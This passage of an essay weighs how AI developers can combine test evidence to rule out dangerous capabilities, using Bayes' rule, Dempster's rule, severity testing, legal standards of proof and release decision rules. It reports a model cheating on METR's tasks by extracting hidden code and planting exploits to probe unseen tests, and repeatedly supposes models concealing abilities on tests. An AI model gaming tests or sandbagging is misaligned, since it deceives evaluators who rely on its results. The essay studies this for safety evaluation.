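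Undercutting evidence reduces how much the clean tests count. Suppose that, instead of using a probe, the developer finds signs that its model recognises tests, and raises c, the chance that a capable model conceals its ability on every test, from 5% to 50%. After the same five clean results, the probability that the model has the capability is then 11.1% instead of 1.29%. In this illustration, the change in c raises the probability more than two independent flags do, although nothing has directly suggested that the model can break into a network. If c were 100%, the clean tests would provide no evidence, and the probability would return to the developer's initial 20%.

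A weakness of using Bayes' rule here is that someone must supply the rates. The 20% rate of false flags is especially important because nearly all the models that reach the probe lack the capability. If the developer estimated this rate from ten models without the capability, of which the probe flagged two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5% to 56%. Across that interval, the probability that a model has the capability after one flag ranges from 1.4% to 24%. The 60% rate must hold for capable models that have already tested clean. Most of these are concealing their ability, and a probe that works on cooperative models may do worse on them.

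The rule also has a problem with zeros. If a developer mistakenly gives a capability a prior probability of exactly zero, no later evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Dempster's rule has the same weakness, and the best-known objection to it depends on a possibility being mistakenly assigned zero.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's two doctors

Glenn Shafer introduced Dempster–Shafer theory in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) described considerable recent interest in it among AI researchers, who hoped it would help expert systems deal with uncertainty. The theory is attractive because it separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it.

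In ordinary probability, someone who is 30% confident that a capability is absent must be 70% confident that it is present. Dempster–Shafer theory lets them put a weight, or "mass", of 0.3 on "absent" and leave 0.7 on "absent or present", which favours neither. Their *belief* in a claim is the total mass that supports it, and the claim's *plausibility* is the total mass that does not contradict it. They serve as lower and upper limits on the claim's probability.

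To combine two reports, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other. Each product goes to whatever the two claims have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds up to one. In symbols, with K as the total conflict,

m(X) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) for every A and B whose overlap is X] ÷ (1 − K)

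Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a second report puts 0.4 on "present" and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. The first report puts 0.3 on "absent", so the conflict between the two is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. After rescaling, "absent" has a mass of 0.20, "present" has 0.32, and 0.48 remains uncommitted. The belief that the capability is present is 0.32, and its plausibility is 0.80. The range is wide because both reports are weak, and the calculation does not include how common such capabilities are.

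Zadeh's objection concerns much more definite reports. *Zadeh Example*, by a retired statistician who wrote software for these calculations, describes the case. One doctor thinks a patient has meningitis with probability 0.99 or a brain tumour with probability 0.01. A second doctor also gives the tumour 0.01 but gives the other 0.99 to concussion. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule multiplies their probabilities for it, 0.01 × 0.01, to get 0.0001. It then discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the 0.0001 to 1. The combined result is therefore that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought almost impossible.

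*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which promotes a rival theory, points out that the result is the same however small a probability each doctor gives the tumour. The tumour would still come out as certain if each doctor had said one in a billion.

Defenders of the rule reply that the strange result came more from how Zadeh modelled the case than from the rule. According to *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni made this argument in 2005. The first doctor gives concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both exclusions are correct, the tumour is the only disease left, and the conclusion is sound.

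This reply seems right to me about what a zero means, but real doctors seldom mean zero. If each doctor gives 0.98 to the disease they favour and 0.01 to each of the others, the rule gives the tumour only 0.5%, and meningitis and concussion just under 50% each. Because all the mass here is on single diseases, the rule does the same multiplication as Bayes' rule for independent reports and diseases that are equally likely at the start. So a Bayesian who used the doctors' zeros would also diagnose a tumour.

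*Zadeh Example* offers another solution. It treats each doctor as having considered only two diseases, and assumes that the patient has a disease that at least one of them diagnosed. The combined result then puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", and the odds against a tumour are about 50 to 1. *DSmT*, another paper from the rival camp, objects that Haenni solves a modified example and leaves the original unsolved. The objection is logically fair, but for someone who has to act on the two diagnoses, correcting a bad description of them is a good solution.

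Another remedy is to discount each doctor's opinion according to the doctor's reliability before combining the two, a method described in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022). Dempster's rule otherwise assumes that both doctors are fully reliable. If we move 10% of each doctor's mass to "any of the three", the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour 1%, with 5% left uncommitted. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that analysts discount only after they have seen an answer they dislike, and that they have no theory for deciding beforehand when to trust the rule. This objection is reasonable unless the 10% is based on the doctors' past record. For capability tests, getting such a record would mean checking the testers on models of known ability, as in the auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues.

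Other theorists have changed the rule itself. The table applies five rules to a milder version of Zadeh's case, in which each doctor gives 0.9 to the disease that doctor favours and 0.1 to the tumour, so the conflict is 0.99. The figures for the first four rules come from *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*.

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Mass on the tumour alone |
|---|---|---|
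| Dempster | Discarded, and the rest scaled up | 1 |
| Smets | Kept as conflict, since the true disease may not be on the list | 0.01 |
| Yager | Moved to "any of the three diseases" | 0.01 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moved to the pair in dispute, with 0.81 on "meningitis or concussion" | 0.01 |
| PCR5 | Divided between the disputed diseases, in proportion to their masses | 0.028 |

Smets' and Yager's rules show the disagreement but provide little information about the patient. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps more of what the doctors said. Its result is close to what most people would conclude, that one of the doctors is probably right but it is unclear which.

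Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, argue that the rule can give unreasonable results even when the conflict between sources is not extreme. Suppose one doctor gives a weight of 0.6 to disease A and 0.4 to "A or B". Another gives 0.8 to disease C and divides the rest equally between "A or B" and "A, B or C". Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged. It would do the same if the second doctor had given 0.1 or 0.95 to C and divided the rest in the same way. Because the first doctor gave no weight to any option that includes C, no later report can make the rule give any weight to C.

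Tchamova and Dezert call this dictatorial power. They reject the defence that C should stay excluded once a fully trusted doctor has excluded it, because the exclusion rests on what only one doctor knows. They prefer PCR5, a rule from the theory Dezert helped found, which would give C a mass of about 0.49 here. Their example shows that low conflict does not guarantee a sensible answer. It is weaker as an argument for PCR5, because dividing the conflict in proportion to the masses, as PCR5 does, is a convention, and a developer would need some reason to think it leads to the truth.

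I think capability testers should avoid reporting that a model certainly lacks an ability. Under either Dempster's rule or Bayes' rule, such a report can cancel every later warning, and the earlier sections give no reason to think that a clean result could ever justify it.

### One set of test runs and three answers

In June 2026, a single set of test runs produced conflicting evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a collection of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The collection had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

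The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, though it thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect the rate.

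| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer notes that under the usual scoring, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model. The highest of the three figures is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

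The cheating undermines trust in all three estimates. METR responded much like Carneades' doctor, who looks at the other symptoms when one is unreliable. It considered other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A strict Pyrrhonist might have suspended judgement about the time horizon, but he would have had to ignore this outside evidence to consider the two sides equally supported.

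When a model cheats on a task, the testers do not learn whether it could have done the task honestly. In Pollock's terms, the cheating undercuts the run as evidence. METR usually scores such a run as a failure, which treats it as evidence that the model lacks the ability. This is reasonable for discouraging inflated scores, but it can understate ability, which is the more dangerous error when the purpose is to rule a capability out. Scoring the run as a success wrongly treats it as evidence that the model could have done the task honestly. But finding an exploit is a real ability too, and it matters if the fear is that a model will break into computer systems.

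Discarding the cheating attempts seems to follow from this, but it causes problems too. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. It would also bias the estimate if the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not do honestly, because the remaining tasks would be the ones it was good at. In that case, 71 hours would be too high.

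A Bayesian would estimate how likely the model was to succeed at each kind of task without cheating. Scoring every attempt as a failure sets that probability to zero, and scoring every attempt as a success sets it to one. The true value is probably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, which here comes from the trend and from similar models. METR's conclusion has this form, although METR did not publish a calculation.

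He would also ask whether the outside evidence could have the same fault. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and the model may have cheated on those benchmarks as well. Cheating would make the model look more capable than it is, so it would not undermine a conclusion that its abilities are unremarkable, but deliberate underperformance would. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

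Dempster's rule is unsuitable for combining the three estimates because it requires independent sources, and they all come from the same runs. The distinction between belief (what the evidence supports) and plausibility (what the evidence does not contradict) is still useful. If each cheating attempt is treated as leaving open whether the system could do the task, 11.3 hours corresponds to belief and over 270 hours to plausibility. A developer that reported only the 11.3-hour figure would be hiding how much uncertainty remained after the tests.

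METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also have caught worse tendencies. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far less of this misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR could more easily reduce part of the present uncertainty by closing the loopholes it found and running the long tasks again. This would produce new evidence about those tasks, which rescoring the old runs cannot do.

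## How strong the evidence must be before a claim is accepted

In the illustrative network example, a model with five clean results still has a 1.29% chance of being able to break into a well-defended network. Its developer must decide whether that is low enough to treat the capability as absent. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have proposed several criteria for such decisions. Some depend only on how probable the claim is and how serious a mistake would be, while others depend on whether the test could have revealed the mistake.

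### A fixed probability threshold

The simplest criterion is a fixed probability, such as 95%. Philosophers call the general idea the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines it as the view that a person should believe a proposition if and only if her degree of belief in it is above a certain threshold. After one clean test, the developer in the example has a 92.3% probability that the capability is absent, so with a 95% threshold she should not yet believe that it is. After a second clean test the probability is 96.7%, and she should.

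Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this criterion can lead to contradictory beliefs. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so a person who follows the Lockean thesis believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through all 1,000. Together these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, but she knows that one will win.

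In 1965, David Makinson described a similar problem without a lottery. A careful author believes every statement in her book, yet admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable. If she is 99% sure of each of 300 statements, and any errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is wrong.

A developer that tests for several dangerous capabilities may have strong enough evidence to accept that each one is absent, but not that all of them are. Suppose it tests for ten and concludes that each has a 97% chance of being absent. Each claim of absence passes a 95% threshold. But if the ten are independent, the probability that all of them are absent is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Depending on how the capabilities are related, it could be as low as 70% or as high as 97%.

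Kyburg avoided the contradiction by denying that someone who rationally believes two claims must also believe that both are true. The lottery player can then believe that each ticket will lose without believing that they all will. This doesn't help the developer, because a release exposes the public to all ten risks at once. The developer should apply its threshold to the claim that none of the ten capabilities is present. If the capabilities are independent, each would need about a 99.5% probability of being absent for the probability that all ten are absent to reach 95%.

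Raising the threshold to 100% would also remove both paradoxes, but it would again require certainty, as the Stoics did. Any lower threshold needs a justification, and the Lockean thesis does not provide one.

### Letting the stakes set the threshold

One way to justify a threshold is to compare what the developer stands to gain and lose. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates this with a man who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. He must either skate or stay off the ice, even though he is only partly confident that it will hold. If a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, he should skate.

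For a release decision, let p be the probability that the capability is present. Releasing the system brings a benefit B if the capability is absent and a loss L if it is present, both measured against withholding the system, which counts as zero. The expected value of release is then

(1 − p)B − pL

Release is better than withholding if this is above zero, which means that B is greater than p(B + L). So the developer should release only if

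p < B/(B + L)

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the limit on the remaining risk is 1%. Carneades held that more important matters call for more checking, and this rule adds a number for how low the remaining risk must be. The table applies the rule to the illustrative example.

| Loss compared with benefit | Release only if p is below | Evidence in the example that meets the limit |
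|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None needed, since the prior is 20% |
| 9 times | 10% | One clean test (7.7%) |
| 19 times | 5% | Two clean tests (3.3%) |
| 99 times | 1% | Five clean tests and one that can expose concealment (0.26%) |
| 999 times | 0.1% | None of the tests described so far |

At 99 times, no number of ordinary clean tests is enough, because concealment keeps the probability at 1.23% or above.

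The rule requires only the ratio between B and L, but critics can object that nobody knows either value. This is a serious difficulty, because it is hard to put a value on a useful research assistant and even harder to put one on an attack that may never happen. A fixed threshold has the same difficulty, because it implies a ratio. A developer that releases whenever it is 95% sure the capability is absent acts as if the loss were 19 times the benefit, even if it has never thought about the loss. Stating the ratio at least allows other people to dispute it.

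The limit also depends on whose benefits and losses the developer counts. A company that counts only its own revenue and legal liability may arrive at a much higher limit than one that counts harm to the public. The rule compares release only with withholding, but a restricted release may be better than either.

### Standards of proof in court

Courts face the same choice between two possible mistakes. In an ordinary civil case in the United States, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969 used decision theory to explain how such standards result from weighing one kind of mistake against the other.

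If wrongly finding for the plaintiff is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Courts have generally declined to adopt a number like this.

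Criminal courts presume innocence because they regard convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. For an AI developer, releasing a system with a dangerous capability is usually a worse mistake than holding back a safe one. The same reasoning therefore supports presuming that the system has the capability and requiring the developer to show otherwise before releasing it.

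### Whether testers should decide what is enough

If the threshold depends on the stakes, whoever sets it makes a moral judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists therefore cannot keep such judgements out of their work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question in that form.

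Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Jeffrey replied that scientists need not take this risk, because they can report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that it is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to a pet monkey but not to a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the batch for both uses, she will make the wrong choice for one of them. If she reports the probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each weigh it against what is at stake.

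Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities. He conceded that the objection raised a serious difficulty for his view, and that science textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

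His proposal still has a practical advantage for capability testing. A 1.29% chance that a model can break into networks might be acceptable if only 50 vetted researchers will use it, and unacceptable if anyone can use it. If the testing team reports that figure instead of "ruled out", the people responsible for each release can decide whether to accept the risk, rather than having the team in effect decide for them.

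Douglas gives a stronger argument against Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they report a probability, when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. The people who later use the probability never see most of these choices. Scientists who ignored the foreseeable consequences of getting them wrong would be avoiding a responsibility that nobody else can take on.

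Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Three separate evaluations of the same slides of rat liver produced different numbers of tumours. In the last evaluation, in 1990, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classification by majority vote. Counting every borderline case as harmless makes dioxins look safer and may contribute to weak regulation, while counting them all as cancer may cause needless expense for industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxins would normally help, but at the two higher doses the pathologists could tell from the liver damage.

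Scientists also disagreed about whether the study showed a safe dose. Each dose group had only 50 female rats. If a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would have about a 60% chance of containing no extra cases. The apparent safe dose might therefore have caused harm that the study was too small to detect.

Capability testers make similar choices. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts. A defender of Jeffrey could reply that METR published all three estimates, so readers could choose for themselves. That works well for one or two important choices. But a large test involves hundreds of small decisions about prompts, time limits and unclear answers, and nobody can report the result under every combination. For these small decisions, testers should settle in advance which mistake is worse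 and handle borderline cases accordingly. When the purpose is to rule out a dangerous capability, this usually means counting a doubtful success as a success.

### Whether the test would have exposed the capability

A claim can be probable even if nobody has tested it properly. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a criterion, severity, that concerns how well a test has probed a claim. As Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, define it, a hypothesis passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

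- The data agree with the hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

For example, a very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if someone who had not mastered it would hardly ever do so well. A low score is less informative about a student who might prefer an easier class, because she can fail on purpose.

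A clean result always agrees with the claim that a capability is absent, so only the second condition is in doubt. Mayo and Spanos warn against the fallacy of acceptance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

In the illustrative example, each test has a 30% chance of missing an ability that the model does not conceal, so five tests would expose such an ability with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The claim that the model has no unconcealed ability has therefore passed a severe test. But these tests have not probed the claim that it has no concealed ability.

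In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) describes the error of comparing a hypothesis with only one of its rivals, which a developer could easily make here. Seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is very poor evidence that exactly 90% of swans are white, because many other percentages also fit the sighting. Likewise, five clean results are more than 400 times as probable if the model lacks the capability as they are if it has the capability and cooperates. That ratio seems decisive only because it leaves out the possibility that the model has the capability and hides it.

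We can combine the cooperative and concealing cases into one overall chance of exposure by using c, the probability that a capable model conceals its ability on every test. Mayo would probably object, because her approach assigns probabilities to hypotheses only when they reflect real frequencies, but combining the cases makes severity easier to compare with probability. The table shows four models, again with invented numbers, after five clean tests like those in the example.

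| Model | Prior | c | Chance that five tests would expose the capability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20% | 5% | 95% | 1.3% |
| A model that shows signs of recognising tests | 20% | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| A small model that would probably conceal the ability if it had it | 1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| An upgrade of a model known to be capable | 99% | 5% | 95% | 84% |

Only the small model meets a 1% limit, although its five tests together had just a 10% chance of exposing the capability if it was present. The probability that the model has the capability was 1% before testing and is 0.9% afterwards. The developer may still be right to release it if there are good grounds for the 1% starting estimate, such as a long record of similar models that could not do the task. But the developer should defend the release on those grounds. Citing the five clean tests would be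 misleading, because they barely lowered the probability.

The last row shows the main weakness of using severity alone. The upgraded model has passed tests that would expose 95% of capable models, yet it probably has the capability, because nearly all models like it do. Mayo replies that severity is meant to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. That is a fair description of her aim, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how probable the claim is as well as how well it has been tested.

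Bayes' rule already takes the severity of the tests into account. As long as incapable models always test clean, the likelihood ratio in the earlier formula is one minus the chance that the tests would expose a capable model. But a developer that reports only the posterior doesn't show whether that figure depends mostly on the tests or on the prior, and the two need different kinds of checking.

Mayo's stronger objection is that Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios used as tests, do not change when researchers keep looking for an impressive result and choose what to report. Suppose a testing team looks at all its runs, finds reasons to discard the successful ones as flawed, and reports that the rest show no sign of the capability. The procedure could hardly have produced any other result, so it is not a severe test. Bayesians can respond by calculating the probability of everything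 the team did, including the discarding, but only if they know about the discarding. A developer can make this easier by setting its scoring rules before the tests begin and reporting every run it excludes.

Mayo's approach also faces a technical objection. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* proves that if testers demand a fixed level of severity, their conclusions need not converge on the truth as they collect more data. They converge if the testers raise the level at a suitable rate. A developer therefore has reason to require higher severity from a large testing programme than from a small one. This objection matters less in practice than concealment does, because a team with a few weeks for testing has far from unlimited data.

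### Evidence about this model and evidence about models in general

Legal philosophers have a related dispute about evidence that makes a claim probable but is not connected to the particular case. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a well-known example in which a bus causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will readily base a finding on the witness but usually not on the market share, though the probability is the same.

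Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a causal explanation in 1986. If the witness is right, she testified as she did partly because the bus was a Blue Bus. The company's market share would be the same whichever bus was involved.

Enoch and his co-authors ask instead whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. They compare two people who believe that their lottery tickets have lost. One relies only on the odds, which give him a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The other has checked the numbers in a newspaper and, allowing for misprints, has the same chance of being wrong. Most people would say that only the second knows her ticket lost. If it had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed her numbers and she would have changed her mind, whereas the first person would have gone on believing that his ticket had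 lost even if it had won.

If a developer believes a model is harmless because most models of its size are harmless, it would believe the same even if this model were an exception. Its belief is not sensitive to the truth, like that of the man who relies on the odds. Testing can make the belief sensitive, but only if a capable version of the model would have done better on the tests. A capable version of the small model in the table probably would not have, because it would probably have hidden its ability.

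Sensitivity is too strict as a general requirement. It is reasonable to believe, without testing, that a pocket calculator cannot design a virus. This belief is insensitive, because the calculator's owner would still hold it even if the calculator could. Enoch and his co-authors claim only that something close to sensitivity matters, not that knowledge always requires it. Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety instead, meaning that a finding could not easily have been wrong. The calculator belief is safe in this sense. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, reply that their account can deal with the counterexamples, and they question whether safety has the value Pardo gives it.

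Other philosophers think ordinary probability can explain the difference. *Just Probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) defends the view that standards of proof are probability thresholds, using Thomson's causal analysis and formal methods of causal inference. In his view, statistics alone are not enough to work out the relevant probability. This fits the developer's problem, because the proportion of past models that had a capability is a reasonable prior, but the developer also needs to know how this model was trained and what would have caused it to fail the tests.

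Enoch, Spectre and Fisher deny that courts should care whether a finding counts as knowledge. They think the effect of statistical evidence on incentives gives courts a practical reason to distrust it. If a court held the Blue Bus Company liable for every accident involving an unidentified bus because of its market share, the company could not avoid liability by keeping its own buses out of accidents. Similarly, if a regulator approved models because similar ones had been harmless, a developer would gain nothing in the approval process by finding out whether its own model was different.

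### How much evidence lies behind the probability

Two developers can arrive at the same probability from different amounts of evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New evidence can move the probability up or down, but it always adds weight. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a probability of 50%, but ten heads in a row should change the second person's estimate more.

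The trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted of murdering her two infant sons, shows why missing evidence can matter. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil later built a probabilistic model of the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes. In their model, the incriminating medical evidence from the trial raises the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. Evidence from her appeal that one of the boys had been ill lowers it to less than 0.5%. The 70% figure could be correctly calculated from the trial evidence and still be a poor basis for a verdict, because an important piece of evidence was missing.

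The developer's illustrative 1.29% also has little weight, because it depends on c, and plausible values of c put the probability above or below a 1% limit. Studying whether the model recognises tests would add more weight than a sixth ordinary test, even if the probability stayed at 1.29%.

The weight of the evidence affects whether a developer should decide today or collect more evidence first. If one affordable experiment could move the estimate across the limit, the developer has a good reason to run it. When no likely result would change the estimate, waiting for more weight would only delay the decision. The usual objection is that weight does not tell anyone what to do. If the developer has to decide today, decision theory requires only the probability and the stakes, so two models with the same 1.29% should get the same treatment. Keynes himself found it hard to say how weight should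 affect action.

### Treating a capability as present without believing in it

Under any of these criteria, a developer may think the capability is probably absent but lack strong enough evidence to rule it out. If people could act only on what they believe, the developer would have to either treat the model as harmless or persuade itself that the model was dangerous.

Around 1990, L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman both distinguished belief from acceptance. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, which a person cannot simply choose to do. Accepting something means choosing to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it.

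Bratman stressed that what people accept can vary with the situation, whereas what they believe normally should not. He imagines owning a chair and a tall ladder that he thinks are equally likely to be in good condition. He takes the chair's condition for granted when he sits on it, but not the ladder's when he is about to climb it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. The ancient sceptic who followed an impression he merely approved of was doing something similar, except that he followed what appeared true to him, while someone who accepts a premise may think it is probably false.

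A developer can accept, for the purpose of planning safeguards, that its model can break into networks, even if it believes there is only about a 1% chance that this is true. Its staff do not have to pretend the danger is likely, and a critic cannot prove the safeguards are a mistake just by showing that it is unlikely.

Jeffrey's paper suggests a reason to think that acceptance is unnecessary. He quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a decision consists in choosing an action, not in accepting a hypothesis. If the probability and the stakes already determine the best action, the developer can just take it. That might be enough for someone who could calculate perfectly, but real companies have hundreds of people making connected decisions about screening, access and security, and they cannot all recalculate the odds each time. Accepting a shared premise lets them work to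 the same plan. It also helps outsiders check the company's conduct, because a company that claims to treat its model as having the hidden capability should be able to show the precautions that follow.

An assumption that suits one purpose can mislead people who use it for another. For example, if a company assumes for safety planning that its model can break into networks, a government that mistakes this for a finding may overestimate how fast AI is advancing. The company should therefore also state how likely it thinks it is that the model has this capability.

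Acceptance does not solve the problem of ten dangers either. Cohen held that anyone who accepts a set of premises is also committed to accepting what follows from them. A developer that plans as though each of the ten capabilities is absent is therefore committed to accepting that all ten are absent, although the chance of this is only 74%. If it plans as though all ten are present, it will probably pay for some safeguards it does not need. That would waste money and cause inconvenience, but wrongly assuming that a capability is absent could expose the public to a danger that no safeguard was designed to stop.

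## Choosing between release, restricted release, more testing and withholding

The B/(B + L) rule covers only full release and withholding, but a developer can also restrict the release or run another test before choosing.

### Three options and two limits

In the illustrative example, after five clean tests, a model has a 1.29% chance of being able to break into a well-defended network. The payoffs are also invented. Full release gains 1 if the capability is absent and loses 99 if it is present. With a restricted release, only vetted users get access and the developer screens their requests. This shuts out some legitimate users, so the benefit falls to 0.8. Suppose the safeguards also prevent nine-tenths of the harm, which cuts the loss to 9.9. Withholding is the baseline, so it scores 0.

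| Option | Capability absent | Capability present | Expected value at 1.29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | −99 | −0.29 |
| Restricted release | 0.8 | −9.9 | 0.66 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that considered only full release and withholding would withhold the model and give up the 0.66.

To see how far this depends on the 1.29%, let p be the probability that the capability is present. Full release is better than restricted release if

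(1 − p) − 99p > 0.8(1 − p) − 9.9p

Collecting terms gives 0.2(1 − p) > 89.1p, so p must be below 0.2/89.3, or 0.22%. Restricted release is better than withholding if

0.8(1 − p) > 9.9p

which means that p must be below 0.8/10.7, or 7.5%. The developer should therefore release the model fully below 0.22%, restrict it between 0.22% and 7.5%, and withhold it above 7.5%.

If withholding were the only alternative, full release would be acceptable up to a 1% chance that the model is harmful. The limit drops to 0.22% because restricted release already secures most of the benefit. Going from restricted to full release gains only 0.2 if the model is harmless, but loses another 89.1 if it is not.

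A disagreement about evidence matters when it could move the probability across one of the limits. Two flags from internal probes raise the probability to 10.5% if the probes are independent, and the developer should then withhold the model. If the second probe always repeats the first probe's result, the probability is 3.8% and restricted release is still best. The developer therefore needs to find out whether the two probes share their errors before acting on the flags. It does not need to settle whether the second probe repeats the first always or only half the time, because restricted release is also best at the 5.0% probability that half the time gives.

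The least certain number in the example is c, the chance that a capable model conceals its ability on every test. If c is 1% instead of 5%, the probability that the model has the capability after five clean tests is 0.31%. If c is 30%, it is 7.0%. Restricted release is the best option for every value of c from 1% to 30%, so a developer can choose it without knowing where c falls within that range. Its expected value drops from 0.77 to 0.05 as c rises.

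### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The best option can differ across a range of probabilities. If c could be as high as 50%, the illustrative probability could be as high as 11.1%, and withholding would be best at that end. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares three rules proposed for such cases. All three exclude an option if another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. They therefore exclude full release here, because restricted release has a higher expected value at every probability above 0.22%.

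One way to choose among the remaining options is to find each option's lowest expected value across the range and take the option whose lowest value is highest. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) defends this rule with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random, many people do not care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this preference, because people who thought black less than 50% likely should be glad to bet on red.

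The worst-case rule does explain it, because a bet on either colour from urn B might have no chance of winning, whereas a bet on either colour from urn A has a 50% chance. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses by this rule exactly when her preferences meet a short list of conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if she likes two options equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. Someone might value a mixture because, for example, tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on from urn B guarantees a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

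In *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, under which an option is admissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. When several options are admissible, other considerations can decide between them, such as how bad each option's worst outcome would be.

The table applies both rules to the illustrative example.

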